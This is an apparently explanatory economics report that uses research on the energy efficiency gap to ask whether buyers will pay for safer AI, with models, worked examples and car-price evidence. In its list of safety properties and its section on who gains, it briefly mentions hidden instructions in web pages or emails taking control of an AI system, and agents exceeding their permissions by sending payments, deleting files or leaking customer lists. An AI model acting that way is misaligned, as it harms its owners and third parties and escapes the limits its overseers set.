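# Will buyers pay for safer AI? Evidence from the energy efficiency gap

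## The energy efficiency gap and the question it raises about AI

The energy efficiency gap is the difference between the level of energy efficiency that would minimise costs and the level people buy. Economists and engineers have argued about it since the oil shocks of the 1970s. Insulation, efficient refrigerators and cars that burn less fuel often cost more upfront but, on paper, save buyers more than the extra cost. Many households and firms still don't buy them. Some researchers conclude that buyers make mistakes or face obstacles in the market. Others suspect that the calculations leave something out.

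Buyers of AI face roughly the same kind of choice. The safer of two otherwise similar AI products is the one that causes fewer or smaller harms to the buyer or to others. It may cost more, run more slowly or refuse more requests. The benefit comes later, as harm avoided, and some of it goes to strangers. If people undervalue efficiency when they buy a car, they may also undervalue safety when they buy AI.

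### Origins of the gap

Before 1973, American policymakers gave little thought to how efficiently the country used energy, because oil was cheap and seemed likely to stay cheap. In *Market Barriers to Energy Efficiency*, Golove and Eto (1996) trace the change to the Arab oil embargo and to a 1976 essay by the physicist Amory Lovins, who argued that a country could get more economic output from less energy.

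Three years later a group at Harvard Business School put a number on the idea. In the book *Energy Future*, Daniel Yergin and the school's Energy Project wrote that a United States seriously committed to conservation might use 30 to 40 percent less energy and live as well as before, or better. Allcott and Greenstone (2012), in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, quote the passage as an early statement of the "win-win" case for efficiency. Mogel (1981), reviewing *Energy Future*, reports that its editors called conservation the "key energy source" and named several obstacles to it. One was the belief that rising energy prices would bring about the right amount of conservation without any help from government. (Plenty of economists still hold some version of that belief.)

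Engineers soon had a standard way to estimate the unused potential. They calculated what each available measure cost per unit of energy saved, plotted the measures from cheapest to most expensive, and identified those that cost less than buying the energy. The Solar Energy Research Institute did this in 1981 for freezers, refrigerators, lighting and other electrical equipment. It found more than 221 terawatt-hours of possible yearly savings by 2000 at or below 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average cost of electricity in 1980. The gap was the difference between the measures that were worth buying according to such a curve and those people bought. Golove and Eto point out, though, that these curves are drawn as if everyone adopted the better equipment immediately and spent nothing on finding or installing it.

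Eric Hirst and Marilyn Brown usually get credit for naming the energy efficiency gap in their 1990 paper "Closing the Efficiency Gap", but the idea was at least a decade older.

The best-known modern estimate comes from the consultancy McKinsey. In *Unlocking Energy Efficiency in the U.S. Economy*, Granade, Creyts and colleagues (2009) modelled 675 energy-saving measures for homes, offices and factories, leaving out transport, and kept those that lowered the total cost of owning and running the equipment. They concluded that investing $520 billion through 2020, not counting the cost of programmes needed to get people to act, would yield energy savings worth more than $1.2 trillion and cut projected consumption by about 23 percent. Even when they discounted future savings by 40 percent a year, more than half of the potential remained. They called this "the puzzle of energy efficiency". Part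 of their explanation was that the savings are spread across more than 100 million buildings and billions of devices, so efficiency is almost nobody's top priority.

Many economists did not believe that buyers were passing up savings as large as McKinsey's figures imply. They reasoned that somebody would already have taken them. Giraudet and Missemer (2023), in *The History of Energy Efficiency in Economics*, recount how Lovins described efficiency as a lunch you are paid to eat. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 1991 that moving from that principle to practice took an "act of faith" that the economic evidence did not warrant. Allcott and Greenstone are nearer to Nordhaus. They accept that buyers miss worthwhile savings in some settings, but find the losses substantially smaller than engineering studies like McKinsey's suggest. Golove and Eto had leaned the other way in 1996, complaining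 that the sceptics had mostly failed to offer a testable alternative explanation.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define the gap. Jaffe and Stavins (1994), in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap*, distinguish five "optimal" levels of efficiency, each with its own gap. An engineer may measure from the level people would reach if every obstacle disappeared, while an economist measures from the level they would reach if only market failures did, so the engineer's gap will be larger. The rest of the disagreement is about causes. Gerarden, Newell and Stavins (2017), in *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap*, sort the proposed explanations into market failures, behavioural explanations, and errors in models and measurements. If errors account for most of the measured gap, the real gap is much smaller. Giraudet and Missemer review the whole debate and find no consensus on how large the benefits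 of efficiency are.

### What a future saving is worth today

All of these estimates depend on comparing money now with money later. In *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, Tsai (2026) considers a car that saves its owner $100 a year in fuel for eight years, about as long as people keep a new car. The savings total $800, but a buyer would be foolish to pay $800 extra for the car, because that money could earn a return in the meantime.

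The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future saving is marked down to compare it with money today. Tsai uses 7 percent, a standard figure in US government cost-benefit analysis. At that rate the first year's $100 is worth $93 now, since $93 invested at 7 percent grows to about $100 in a year. The eighth year's $100 is worth only $58. Adding up all eight gives the present value of the savings:

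100/1.07 + 100/1.07² + … + 100/1.07⁸ ≈ 597

So the more efficient car is worth about $600 more than an otherwise identical one. A buyer who cares about nothing else would pay at most $600 for the extra efficiency, and this maximum is called the buyer's willingness to pay. That buyer should accept a price difference of $400 but refuse one of $700, and an observer who saw only the refusal might wrongly blame it on short-sightedness.

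The answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent the same savings are worth about $702 today, and at 20 percent only about $384. Economists also work backwards, using what a buyer will pay to infer an implicit discount rate. Someone who will pay at most $384 extra for the efficient car is behaving as if their discount rate were 20 percent. Jerry Hausman made an early estimate of this kind from purchases of room air conditioners, and Giraudet and Missemer report that the rates he found were well above market interest rates. His result led to many attempts to measure how much of a future saving buyers take into account.

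Large policy decisions can depend on the same calculation. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Tsai, who opposes the repeal, the agency's own baseline analysis estimated that it would cost society a net $180 billion. When the agency counted fuel savings for only the first two and a half years of ownership, the net loss became a net benefit of $790 billion. The agency reasoned that buyers look only a few years ahead. Tsai objects that owners keep saving fuel in later years, whether or not they considered those savings when they bought the vehicle.

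### How researchers find out what people would pay

Researchers cannot observe willingness to pay directly, so they either ask people what they would pay (stated preference) or look at what people buy (revealed preference). Asking is cheap and works for products that do not exist yet, but respondents do not have to spend the money they say they would.

The two can diverge for AI too. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI models on everyday consumer tasks, asked people what they would pay for AI help with various activities and compared the resulting ranking with outside measures, such as household spending on legal fees and lawyers' wages for "using legal services". The outside measures accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation in the survey ranking. The survey could still be right, because people may care a great deal about something they spend very little on. One of the paper's examples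 is managing their finances well.

A cleverer method makes people bid with real money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents if they succeeded. The researchers then drew a price at random. Participants who had bid at least that price paid it and did the task with the tool, and the others did not get to use it. Because the bid determined whether participants bought the chance but not what they paid, they had nothing to gain by bidding more or less than they thought it was worth. A bid of 25 cents makes sense only for someone who thinks they are fairly likely to succeed.

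*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) uses real bids to value something closer to safety, a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak the user's data. The average bid was close to the theoretically optimal amount, which counts against the expectation that buyers neglect this sort of protection. Such bids are close to revealed preference because money changes hands, but the sums are small and people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a shop.

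### Who buys AI, and what they would be buying

"AI buyers" covers people in very different positions. Many individuals use a chatbot on a free plan. For them, any drawback of a safer version would be something other than a higher price, such as slower answers, refused requests or an extra confirmation step. Other individuals pay a monthly fee and could in principle pay a higher one.

Firms buy access to a model and build it into their own work or products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models charging them by the token (a small chunk of text) or by flat subscription. In the paper's running example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. A traveller asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. The traveller had no say in which model the agency used. Governments, the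 remaining large group of buyers, use public money to buy AI for their own offices and can write conditions into the contract.

Safety and reliability, in this setting, come down to four properties:

- **Fewer wrong answers.** The system invents fewer facts, makes fewer errors in code or arithmetic, and does not give confident advice it has no basis for.
- **Resistance to attack.** An outsider cannot easily take control of the system, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that it will read.
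- **Staying within instructions.** A system with permission to draft a payment does not go on to send it.
- **Refusal to help with serious misuse**, such as building a weapon or running a large fraud.

These differ in who benefits. When a company uses AI to write its software, the company itself gets most of the benefit of fewer errors. This is a private benefit, the part of a product's safety or efficiency that saves the buyer money or trouble, much like the fuel saving on the car. Refusing misuse prevents external harm, which is damage to people who are neither buyer nor seller and is not reflected in the price. A law-abiding customer gains almost nothing when the system refuses somebody else's request for help with a weapon, and may lose a little when it refuses a legitimate question that looks similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that private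 companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

Careless buyers are also not the only possible reason for too little safety. The firms in Tsoy's model maximise profit and take the cost of accidents fully into account. Even so, the company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. (The model deals with everyday errors and leaves catastrophic risks aside.)

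### The argument from analogy

The case for expecting trouble with AI buyers, on the strength of the energy research, has five steps.

1. *Buyers undervalue energy savings.* This premise falls if buyers turn out to pay close to the full present value of the savings once the analyst has counted every real cost of the efficient product.
2. *They do so because of features of the choice, such as a benefit that is late, uncertain and hard to see.* It would fail if the cause were something peculiar to energy, such as the way regulators set electricity prices.
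3. *Choices of AI share those features.* A subscriber who notices bad answers within days and can switch products next month would be a counterexample, and enough such subscribers would sink the premise.
4. *So buyers will undervalue safer AI.* Even if the first three steps hold, something particular to AI could push the other way, such as a public fear of the technology strong enough to make people pay too much for safety.
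5. *So policy should step in.* That does not follow if the available remedies cost more than the mistakes they correct, or if regulators cannot tell which product is the safer one.

The fifth step can also be reached without the other four. Allcott and Greenstone complain that energy debates often conflate two problems: buyers who neglect their own savings, and energy prices that leave out the damage energy use does to others. A driver who accounts for every future dollar of fuel still has no financial reason to count the exhaust that other people breathe. Similarly, a firm could account for every risk its chatbot poses to the firm itself, pay exactly what the safer version is worth to it, and spend nothing on protecting others. The case for policy would then rest on external harm, even if buyers made no mistakes.

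## What it means to undervalue safety

Someone who turns down an efficient car may be making a mistake, or may drive very little. We can only tell which if we know what the efficiency is worth to that person. Allcott and Greenstone use a short model to calculate this, with separate terms for the savings buyers neglect and the harm buyers do to others.

### The model

A household or firm chooses between two versions of something that uses energy. It pays for the product in one period and runs it in the next. A buyer who counts everything correctly takes the efficient version if

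p·m·(e0 − e1)/(1 + r) − ξ > c

For a car, e0 is the fuel the ordinary version burns per mile, and e1 is the smaller amount the efficient version burns. If the buyer drives m miles, the efficient version saves m·(e0 − e1) gallons, and multiplying by the fuel price p gives the saving in dollars. Dividing by 1 + r converts that saving to its present value, where r is the discount rate between the two periods. The hidden cost ξ (xi) covers real drawbacks that the analyst's figures leave out. It can be negative if the figures leave out benefits instead, such as a well-insulated house being less draughty as well as cheaper to heat. Everything to the left of the inequality sign is the buyer's willingness to pay for the efficient version, and c is its extra price.

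The model treats all the savings as a single sum. For example, saving $100 a year on fuel for eight years is worth about $600 today, at a discount rate of 7 percent.

Allcott and Greenstone then add the valuation weight γ (gamma), the share of the true saving that the buyer acts on:

γ·p·m·(e0 − e1)/(1 + r) − ξ > c

A buyer with a γ of 0.5 treats the $600 as $300, turns down the efficient car at an extra $400, and ends up $200 worse off. Undervaluation means that γ is below 1. It can also be above 1, if buyers overvalue the savings.

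A buyer can have a low γ without being careless. Buyers may not know what they would save, may know but not think about it in the shop, or may be unable to borrow at a reasonable rate. γ can also be low for a landlord who knows exactly how good the new boiler is but cannot convince tenants to pay more rent for it.

γ and the implicit discount rate are closely linked. A buyer who will pay at most $384 for the car's $600 of savings could be discounting at 20 percent, or at 7 percent with a γ of 0.64. But the same γ implies a different discount rate when the product's life changes. If the saving lasted only one year, a buyer with the same γ would pay $60 for something worth $93, and the implicit discount rate would rise to about 66 percent. For products with short lives, γ is the more sensible measure.

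Society's test is slightly different:

(p + φ)·m·(e0 − e1)/(1 + r) − ξ > c

Here φ (phi) is the external harm from each unit of energy, such as the damage a gallon's exhaust does to other people. γ no longer appears because the social calculation counts every saving in full.

### Two failures with different cures

Suppose first that γ is 1 and φ is positive. Buyers weigh their own fuel costs correctly, but fuel is too cheap because its price leaves out the harm from exhaust. They buy too many inefficient cars and drive them too much. A tax equal to that harm, φ per gallon, corrects both decisions. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. A subsidy for efficient cars would correct only the choice of car, and people would still drive too much.

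Now suppose that φ is zero and γ is below 1. Drivers already pay the full cost of every gallon, so they drive the right amount once they own a car, but they buy too few efficient cars. The most direct remedy is to remove the cause, for example by telling uninformed buyers what they would save. If that is not enough, a subsidy can make up the difference. A fuel tax high enough to get people to buy the right number of efficient cars would make them drive too little.

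Allcott and Greenstone conclude that subsidies and standards for efficient products may be justified only when direct measures, such as giving buyers information, cannot fix the buyers' failure.

When both failures are present, their remedies interfere with each other. A buyer who ignores part of the fuel bill also ignores part of any fuel tax included in it. Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2014), in *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities*, find that the best policy then tends to be an energy tax somewhat below the damage from energy use, combined with a larger subsidy for efficient products.

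The terminology is inconsistent. Gerarden and colleagues use "energy paradox" for people's failure to adopt a technology that would pay off for them, and "energy-efficiency gap" for their failure to adopt one that would benefit society as a whole. Allcott and Greenstone use "gap" for a γ below 1, which Gerarden and colleagues would call the paradox. In the model, the paradox always causes a social loss, because an efficient car that pays off for its owner also gives everyone else cleaner air. But as Gerarden and colleagues point out, efficient technology can spread too slowly for society's good even when every consumer makes the best choice for themselves.

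### Translating the model to AI

Allcott and Greenstone wrote about cars, air conditioners and light bulbs. The translation to AI in this table is this report's own.

| Symbol | For a car | For an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| m | Miles driven | Answers or actions the buyer gets from the system |
| e0, e1 | Fuel per mile, ordinary and efficient version | Harm rate: failures per answer, ordinary and safer version |
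| p | Price of a gallon | The buyer's own loss per failure |
| φ | Harm to others per gallon | Other people's loss per failure |
| ξ | Hidden cost, such as weaker acceleration | Hidden cost, such as slower answers |
| c | Extra price of the efficient car | Extra price of the safer version |

The discount rate r and the weight γ mean the same as before.

Some of these terms fit AI better than others. Drivers can read the price of petrol, p, on signs by the road, but buyers of AI have no published figure for the cost of a wrong answer. That cost can range from nothing to the expense of a lawsuit, so p has to be an average.

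The harm rate also varies much more between buyers than fuel use per mile does. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models huge numbers of variations on the same school maths problems. On one problem about coloured golf balls, 82 percent of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A firm whose work never involved that fraction would see a far lower failure rate than the average, while a firm whose work often involved it might see a far higher one.

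Multiplying m by e also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. Tsoy likewise assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the number of tokens. This assumption seems reasonable for ordinary errors but less so for attacks. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and increases the damage they can do once inside. If the firm starts with equal deployment and security spending (in the model's units) and doubles only deployment, its expected loss rises by a factor of about 2.7.

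### A worked example

A firm gets 20,000 answers a month from an AI system, and 2 percent of them contain an error. A safer version has an error rate of 1 percent, which would reduce the firm's errors from 400 a month to 200. Each error costs the firm $5 in staff time and refunds, so the safer version saves it $1,000 a month. The safer version is also slower, which costs the firm $200. The discount rate makes almost no difference over a single month and can be left out.

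If the extra price is $600, the firm should buy, and it would come out $200 a month ahead. It will buy only if

γ × 1,000 − 200 > 600

and therefore only if γ is above 0.8. A firm with a γ of 0.7 acts as if the safer version were worth $500 and refuses it. That is a private loss, the AI equivalent of the energy paradox.

Showing this firm the true cost of its errors might push γ above 0.8, which would lead it to buy. A subsidy of a little over $100 a month would also get it to buy. So would a charge of 75 cents per error, but each error would then cost the firm $5.75 when the real damage is $5, and the firm would use AI less than it should.

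If the extra price were $1,200 instead, even a perfectly informed firm would be right to refuse, because its true willingness to pay is $800. But suppose each error also did $3 of harm to someone outside the firm, such as a customer who spends an hour on the phone correcting a bill. The total harm avoided would then be $8 × 200, or $1,600. Subtracting the $200 hidden cost leaves $1,400, so society would gain $200 from a purchase that the firm has no reason to make.

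Information would not help in this second case, since γ is already 1. If the firm had to pay $3 for each error, it would buy the safer version. It would also have a reason to check the AI's answers more carefully and to stop using AI for jobs where errors are frequent. A subsidy for the safer version gives it neither incentive. Subsidies for efficient cars have the same problem, because people still drive the cars too much.

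Firms also differ, which makes subsidies hard to target. Suppose a second firm has a γ of 1 but gets only 14,000 answers a month. The safer version would save it $700, or $500 after the same hidden cost, so it sensibly refuses to pay an extra $600. The first firm with a γ of 0.7 would also pay at most $500, so a subsidy of $110 would persuade both to buy. The first firm's purchase would create $200 of real value, while the second's would waste $100. If there were three firms of the second kind for every one of the first, the subsidy would do more harm than good, even though it would lead many firms to buy safer AI. Allcott and Greenstone warn of this problem in energy, where subsidies may go mostly to environmentalists and homeowners who already choose well.

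These calculations treat the extra price of the better product as the real cost of making it better. That is a fair approximation for thicker insulation, but an AI supplier may charge $1,200 more for a safer version that costs it only $300 more to provide. The other $900 is a transfer between companies, not a cost to society. Society would gain from the purchase even if there were no external harm to prevent, because the firm's $800 benefit exceeds the $300 cost. The firm would still be right to refuse, because its benefit is less than the $1,200 it would pay. Its refusal would be a sign that the supplier had market power or was recovering its research costs, not that anyone had undervalued safety.

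The model also takes the two versions as given, so it cannot explain why a supplier never developed the safer one. Explaining that requires a model of suppliers, such as Tsoy's. But Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it is closer to the private test than to the social one.

### Who gains from each kind of safety

The buyer's share of the benefit depends on the kind of safety. Records of past incidents give a rough idea of that share.

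Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong and who was harmed. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the system. When users were harmed, the most common cause was invented facts. Non-users were harmed mainly by people who used AI maliciously or without disclosing it. The databases probably exaggerate the share of incidents that harmed non-users, because the news covers deepfakes of politicians but not wrong figures that an accountant catches. Li and colleagues also note that an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found instead that the vast majority harmed the person using the system.

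Users and buyers are also often different people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorts 962 incidents by who was harmed, with a separate category for people who encounter an AI system only because they are doing something else, such as applying for a job. An applicant rejected by a faulty system may have used it directly, but the employer bought it. The applicant's loss belongs in φ, except for any part the employer bears through a lawsuit or a missed hire.

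Company filings give a more direct view of which harms businesses expect to pay for. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that could matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include false output, unreliable performance and security holes. The figure was less than half for discrimination and privacy, and 2 percent for harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

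These figures fit the idea that p is large for system failures and close to zero for social harms, but they don't prove it. A company may leave out a risk because the risk will cost it nothing, or because it has overlooked a real cost, which would be a low γ. Allmendinger and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but they cannot tell the two apart because they observe what companies disclosed and not what the incidents cost them. Buyers may be less attentive to these risks than suppliers are. Companies that had supplied the AI system had already disclosed the type of risk in 58 percent of incidents, compared with 24 percent for companies that had only deployed it. But the deployers may instead be relying on general warnings about defective products.

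With this evidence in mind, the four kinds of safety can be put in rough order, from mostly private to almost entirely external.

Of the benefits of safer AI, the buyer keeps the largest share of the benefit from fewer wrong answers, at least when a firm uses the answers itself. If the system writes bad code for the firm's own website, the firm has to fix it. A larger share of the harm falls on people outside the firm when the answers go to customers or patients, or into a court filing.

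When an AI system doesn't stay within its instructions, who is harmed depends on what the system has permission to do. An agent that deletes its owner's files harms its owner, while one that emails the owner's customer list to a stranger also harms the customers.

Resistance to attack is mixed for a similar reason. The firm that suffers a breach loses money and business, and the people whose records it held may deal with identity theft for years. In Choi's model, breach losses that fall on outsiders widen the range of conditions in which society would want a firm to deploy less AI as the technology improves.

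Refusal to help with serious misuse is at the far end. Law-abiding buyers gain almost nothing from it, so p is about zero. Whatever the value of γ, multiplying it by zero gives zero, and the best-informed buyer in the world will pay nothing for this kind of safety. For a fraudster, p is negative, because what everyone else calls a failure is the service he wants. It makes no sense to say that buyers "undervalue" refusals in the way that drivers undervalue fuel savings. (A company that runs a public chatbot is a partial exception, since its name will be in the headline.)

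### Rare catastrophes

The model works least well for extremely rare, disastrous failures. Suppose the firm with 20,000 answers a month faces a 2-in-100-million chance per answer of a disaster that would cost it $10 million, and a safer version halves that chance. The safer version prevents 0.0002 disasters a month, or about one every 400 years, so it is worth $2,000 a month to the firm. If the true difference in risk were ten times smaller, it would be worth $200 a month.

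The firm has no practical way to find out which figure is right. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the standard rule that after n tests without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A month of 20,000 clean answers therefore shows that the rate is probably below 1 in 6,700. To show that it was below 1 in 100 million, the firm would need 300 million clean answers, which would take 1,250 years at its current pace.

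Kim and colleagues found that the models' failures clustered on particular inputs. By concentrating their tests there instead of waiting for failures to turn up, they cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They could then distinguish models that looked identical on ordinary tests. Of two models that were both more than 99.9 percent accurate, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. But the method requires some observed failures, and they had to leave out cases where failures were too rare to detect on their budget.

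The supplier is in a better position than any single customer to judge the risk of rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions every day. At a billion queries a day, a 1-in-100-million failure happens ten times daily. The paper's method estimates such risks before release by measuring how the probability of the worst responses grows with the number of test queries, then extrapolating. Its forecasts are imperfect and can depend on which queries the testers chose.

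Because γ is the share of the *true* saving that a buyer acts on, nobody can estimate it without knowing the true saving. A firm that refuses to pay $500 a month for protection against the disaster may be neglecting a $2,000 benefit or correctly declining a $200 one. A firm that pays $5,000 may be overvaluing safety, or it may be unwilling to risk its own survival, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss.

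For the largest disasters, the private share is almost zero, because a firm worth $10 million cannot lose more than that. If the disaster did $10 billion of damage, the safer version would still be worth $2,000 a month to the firm, but about $2 million a month to society. Similarly, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI developers do not account for the costs of catastrophic risks when they decide what to release and how far to scale it. So even if γ could be measured here, it would explain very little of the shortfall.

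### Subscriptions that can be cancelled

Someone who buys a car commits to its fuel use for years, and much of the energy debate is about how people weigh those distant savings. A monthly subscription commits the buyer for only a month, so discounting barely reduces the value of any savings. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, $1,000 saved a month from now is worth $994 today. Even at 20 percent, it is worth $985. Impatience alone would have the same effect as a γ of 0.8 only if the buyer's discount rate were more than 1,300 percent a year.

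The buyer can also learn from a trial. The firm in the worked example could use the safer version for a month, see its errors fall from 400 to 200, and keep it or switch back. If it still refused a product that would save it $200 a month, short-sightedness would be a poor explanation. More likely, nobody at the firm is counting errors, or the manager who chooses the software never hears the complaints.

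Small customers have a harder time learning from experience that the safer version makes fewer errors. Someone who asks 100 questions a month would get, on average, two errors from the ordinary version and one from the safer version, and random variation can easily hide a difference that small.

Cancelling the subscription also doesn't prevent harm from work the system has already done. If the system wrote code with a security hole in March, the firm still has that code after it switches products in April, and attackers may not find the hole for years. A $1,000 loss three years away is worth $816 today at a 7 percent discount rate, and $579 at 20 percent. For failures like this one, AI buyers are in roughly the same position as someone choosing a car, who has to weigh the price today against fuel costs years later.

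## How much of a future saving buyers count: evidence from cars and appliances

The argument about AI buyers starts from the premise that people undervalue energy savings, meaning their γ is below 1. Economists have tested this mostly with cars, because there are good records of car prices, fuel use and fuel prices. The main recent estimates of γ range from about 0.2 to 1. This spread reflects both real differences between buyers and the researchers' own assumptions.

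### Why the early estimates lost credit

In a 1979 study of room air conditioners, Jerry Hausman inferred households' discount rates from how they traded off price against electricity use. He estimated an average of about 20 percent a year, with higher rates for poorer households.

Researchers later applied similar methods to cars in cross-sectional studies, which compare different products bought at around the same time. They used data on many purchases to estimate how strongly buyers reacted to price, fuel economy, power, size and other features. If a dollar on the price put buyers off twice as much as a dollar of future fuel, γ was 0.5.

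Efficient cars differ from inefficient ones in many other ways, and some of those differences aren't recorded in any data. Suppose the less efficient of two cars has a quieter cabin and better seats. People pay more for it, and a researcher with no data on those features concludes that buyers don't mind the higher fuel bill. Sallee, West and Fan (2015), in *Do Consumers Recognize the Value of Fuel Economy?*, say that the method "lacks credibility" for this reason.

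The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the literature in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the analysis behind its repeal of vehicle standards. It notes that critics also questioned the statistical techniques meant to deal with the hidden differences, and that some results changed with the computer algorithm and its starting values. The estimates varied so much that it was hard to conclude anything from them.

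### Watching prices move

Newer studies follow the same car models over time. Suppose two used cars each have 80,000 miles of driving left, after discounting distant miles. One gets 20 miles to the gallon and will burn 4,000 gallons, while the other gets 40 and will burn 2,000. If fuel goes up by $1 a gallon and buyers expect it to stay there, they should expect the first car to cost $4,000 more to run and the second $2,000 more.

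The less efficient car should therefore lose $2,000 in value relative to the more efficient one. If it loses only $1,000, γ is 0.5. The seats don't affect this estimate, because they are the same before and after the change in fuel prices.

This method works best for used cars. The number of 2005 Toyota Camrys made is already fixed, so a fall in demand has to show up entirely in their price. Makers of new cars can respond to a fall in demand by cutting production, and the price then falls by less than buyers' willingness to pay does.

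EPA compares six studies of this general kind. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, and Allcott and Wozny (2014), in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox*, use changes in fuel prices much as in the example. So do Leard, Linn and Springel (2023), in *Vehicle Attribute Tradeoffs and the Distributional Effects*, a working paper published in a journal in 2025. Leard, Linn and Zhou (2023), in *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?*, look at how car prices changed when manufacturers put new engine technology into existing models. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2019), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, use a correction to the official fuel economy ratings of Hyundais and Kias.

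Sallee and colleagues make the closest comparison, between cars of exactly the same type, sold in the same month, that differ only in mileage. A Ford Taurus with 50,000 miles has more driving left than one with 60,000, so a rise in fuel prices adds more to its remaining fuel bill. If buyers account for this, the price difference between the two cars should shrink. The data come from wholesale auctions, where the buyers are dealers, but the researchers also checked that changes in wholesale prices feed through roughly one for one to consumer prices.

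| Study | Vehicles | What changed | γ (discount rate) | γ under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busse and colleagues | New and used, 1999–2008 | Fuel price | 0.62–1.00 (6–7%) | 0.54–0.87 at 1–3%; 0.73–1.17 at 10–12%; 0.81–1.19 at 6–7% if buyers expect the fuel price in futures markets |
| Allcott and Wozny | Used, 1999–2008 | Fuel price | 0.76 (6%) | 0.67 at a lower rate; 0.87 at a higher one; 0.55 at 6% if buyers expect today's fuel price to last |
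| Sallee and colleagues | Used, 1993–2008 | Fuel price, for cars with different mileage | 1.01 (5%) | 1.42 at 10% |
| Leard, Linn and Zhou | New, 2009–2014 | Engine technology | 0.54 (1.3%) | 0.77 at 7%; 0.57 with official forecasts of fuel prices |
| Gillingham and colleagues | New, 2011–2014 | Fuel economy rating | 0.16–0.39 (4%) | 0.13–0.33 at 1%; 0.23–0.58 at 12% |
| Leard, Linn and Springel | New, 2010–2018 | Fuel price | 0.22 | 0.06–0.76 for different groups of buyers, in a 2019 version |

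The ranges from Busse and colleagues depend on which cars they compare, such as the most efficient quarter with the least efficient quarter. In Europe, Grigolon, Reynaert and Verboven (2018) found a γ of 0.91 at a discount rate of 6 percent.

### What moves the estimates

The discount rate affects γ because the denominator of γ is the present value of the fuel savings. If someone pays an extra $300 for a car that saves $100 a year for eight years, an analyst who discounts at 7 percent values the savings at about $600 and reports a γ of 0.5. The same purchase gives a γ of 0.43 at 3 percent and 0.78 at 20 percent.

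Some of the disagreement in the table disappears when the studies use similar discount rates. Leard, Linn and Zhou's estimate of 0.54 assumes that buyers discount future savings at only 1.3 percent a year. At 7 percent it rises to 0.77, close to Allcott and Wozny's 0.76. Rates of 5 or 6 percent are close to what people pay on car loans, so they are reasonable for most buyers but too low for those with bad credit.

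Buyers' expectations about fuel prices matter almost as much. If fuel prices jump but everyone expects them to fall back soon, lifetime fuel costs rise only a little, and even a small drop in the price of a car that uses a lot of fuel can mean that buyers are fully counting those costs. Allcott and Wozny get 0.76 when they assume that buyers expect what the oil futures market expects, and 0.55 when they assume that buyers expect today's price to last. The lower figure deserves at least as much weight, because Sallee and colleagues cite evidence that consumers do expect today's price to last and that this forecast has predicted oil prices about as well as futures markets have.

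Researchers also have to assume how far people drive and how soon cars are scrapped. When Leard, Linn and Zhou used Busse and colleagues' assumptions on both, their estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.73 at the same discount rate.

Even with all of these fixed, the choice of statistical model can change the answer. Sallee and colleagues get 1.01 when they let each type of car lose value in its own way and have its own monthly price swings. Simpler versions of the model gave 0.76, 0.74 and 0.41 from the same 1.4 million sales, and an economist who had stopped at 0.41 would have reported severe undervaluation. Sallee and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the most flexible version is the most believable.

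Older cars are where the used-car studies agree that γ is low. For cars with more than 100,000 miles on the clock, Sallee and colleagues' estimate drops to 0.30. Allcott and Wozny find 0.93 for cars one to three years old, and a figure close to Sallee's for the oldest ones. People who buy old cars may be ignoring fuel costs, but they may also pay higher interest or plan to drive less than average. (Very old cars that turn up at auction are also an odd selection, since most are not worth the trip.)

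### The Hyundai and Kia restatement

On 2 November 2012, EPA announced that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many of their cars. The agency had found a large discrepancy in an audit of the Hyundai Elantra, and then found others. It alleged that the companies had chosen favourable test results instead of averaging all of them. The companies blamed a procedural error.

The correction covered 13 major models from the 2011 to 2013 model years, about 1.6 million vehicles. Ratings fell by one to six miles per gallon, and by one or two for most cars. More than 900,000 of the cars had already been sold, and the companies offered to pay their owners for the extra fuel. Later buyers got no compensation, but they saw the new rating on the window label and on car comparison websites, which changed immediately.

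This is close to ideal for a researcher because the cars on the dealers' lots were physically the same on 3 November as on 1 November, and only the public information about them had changed. It is also the closest parallel in the energy research to news about an AI product's hidden quality, such as an evaluator announcing that a model makes more errors than its supplier had reported.

Gillingham and colleagues compared price changes for these cars with price changes for similar cars, including Hyundais and Kias whose ratings had not changed. The affected cars became 1.2 percent cheaper, or $294 on average.

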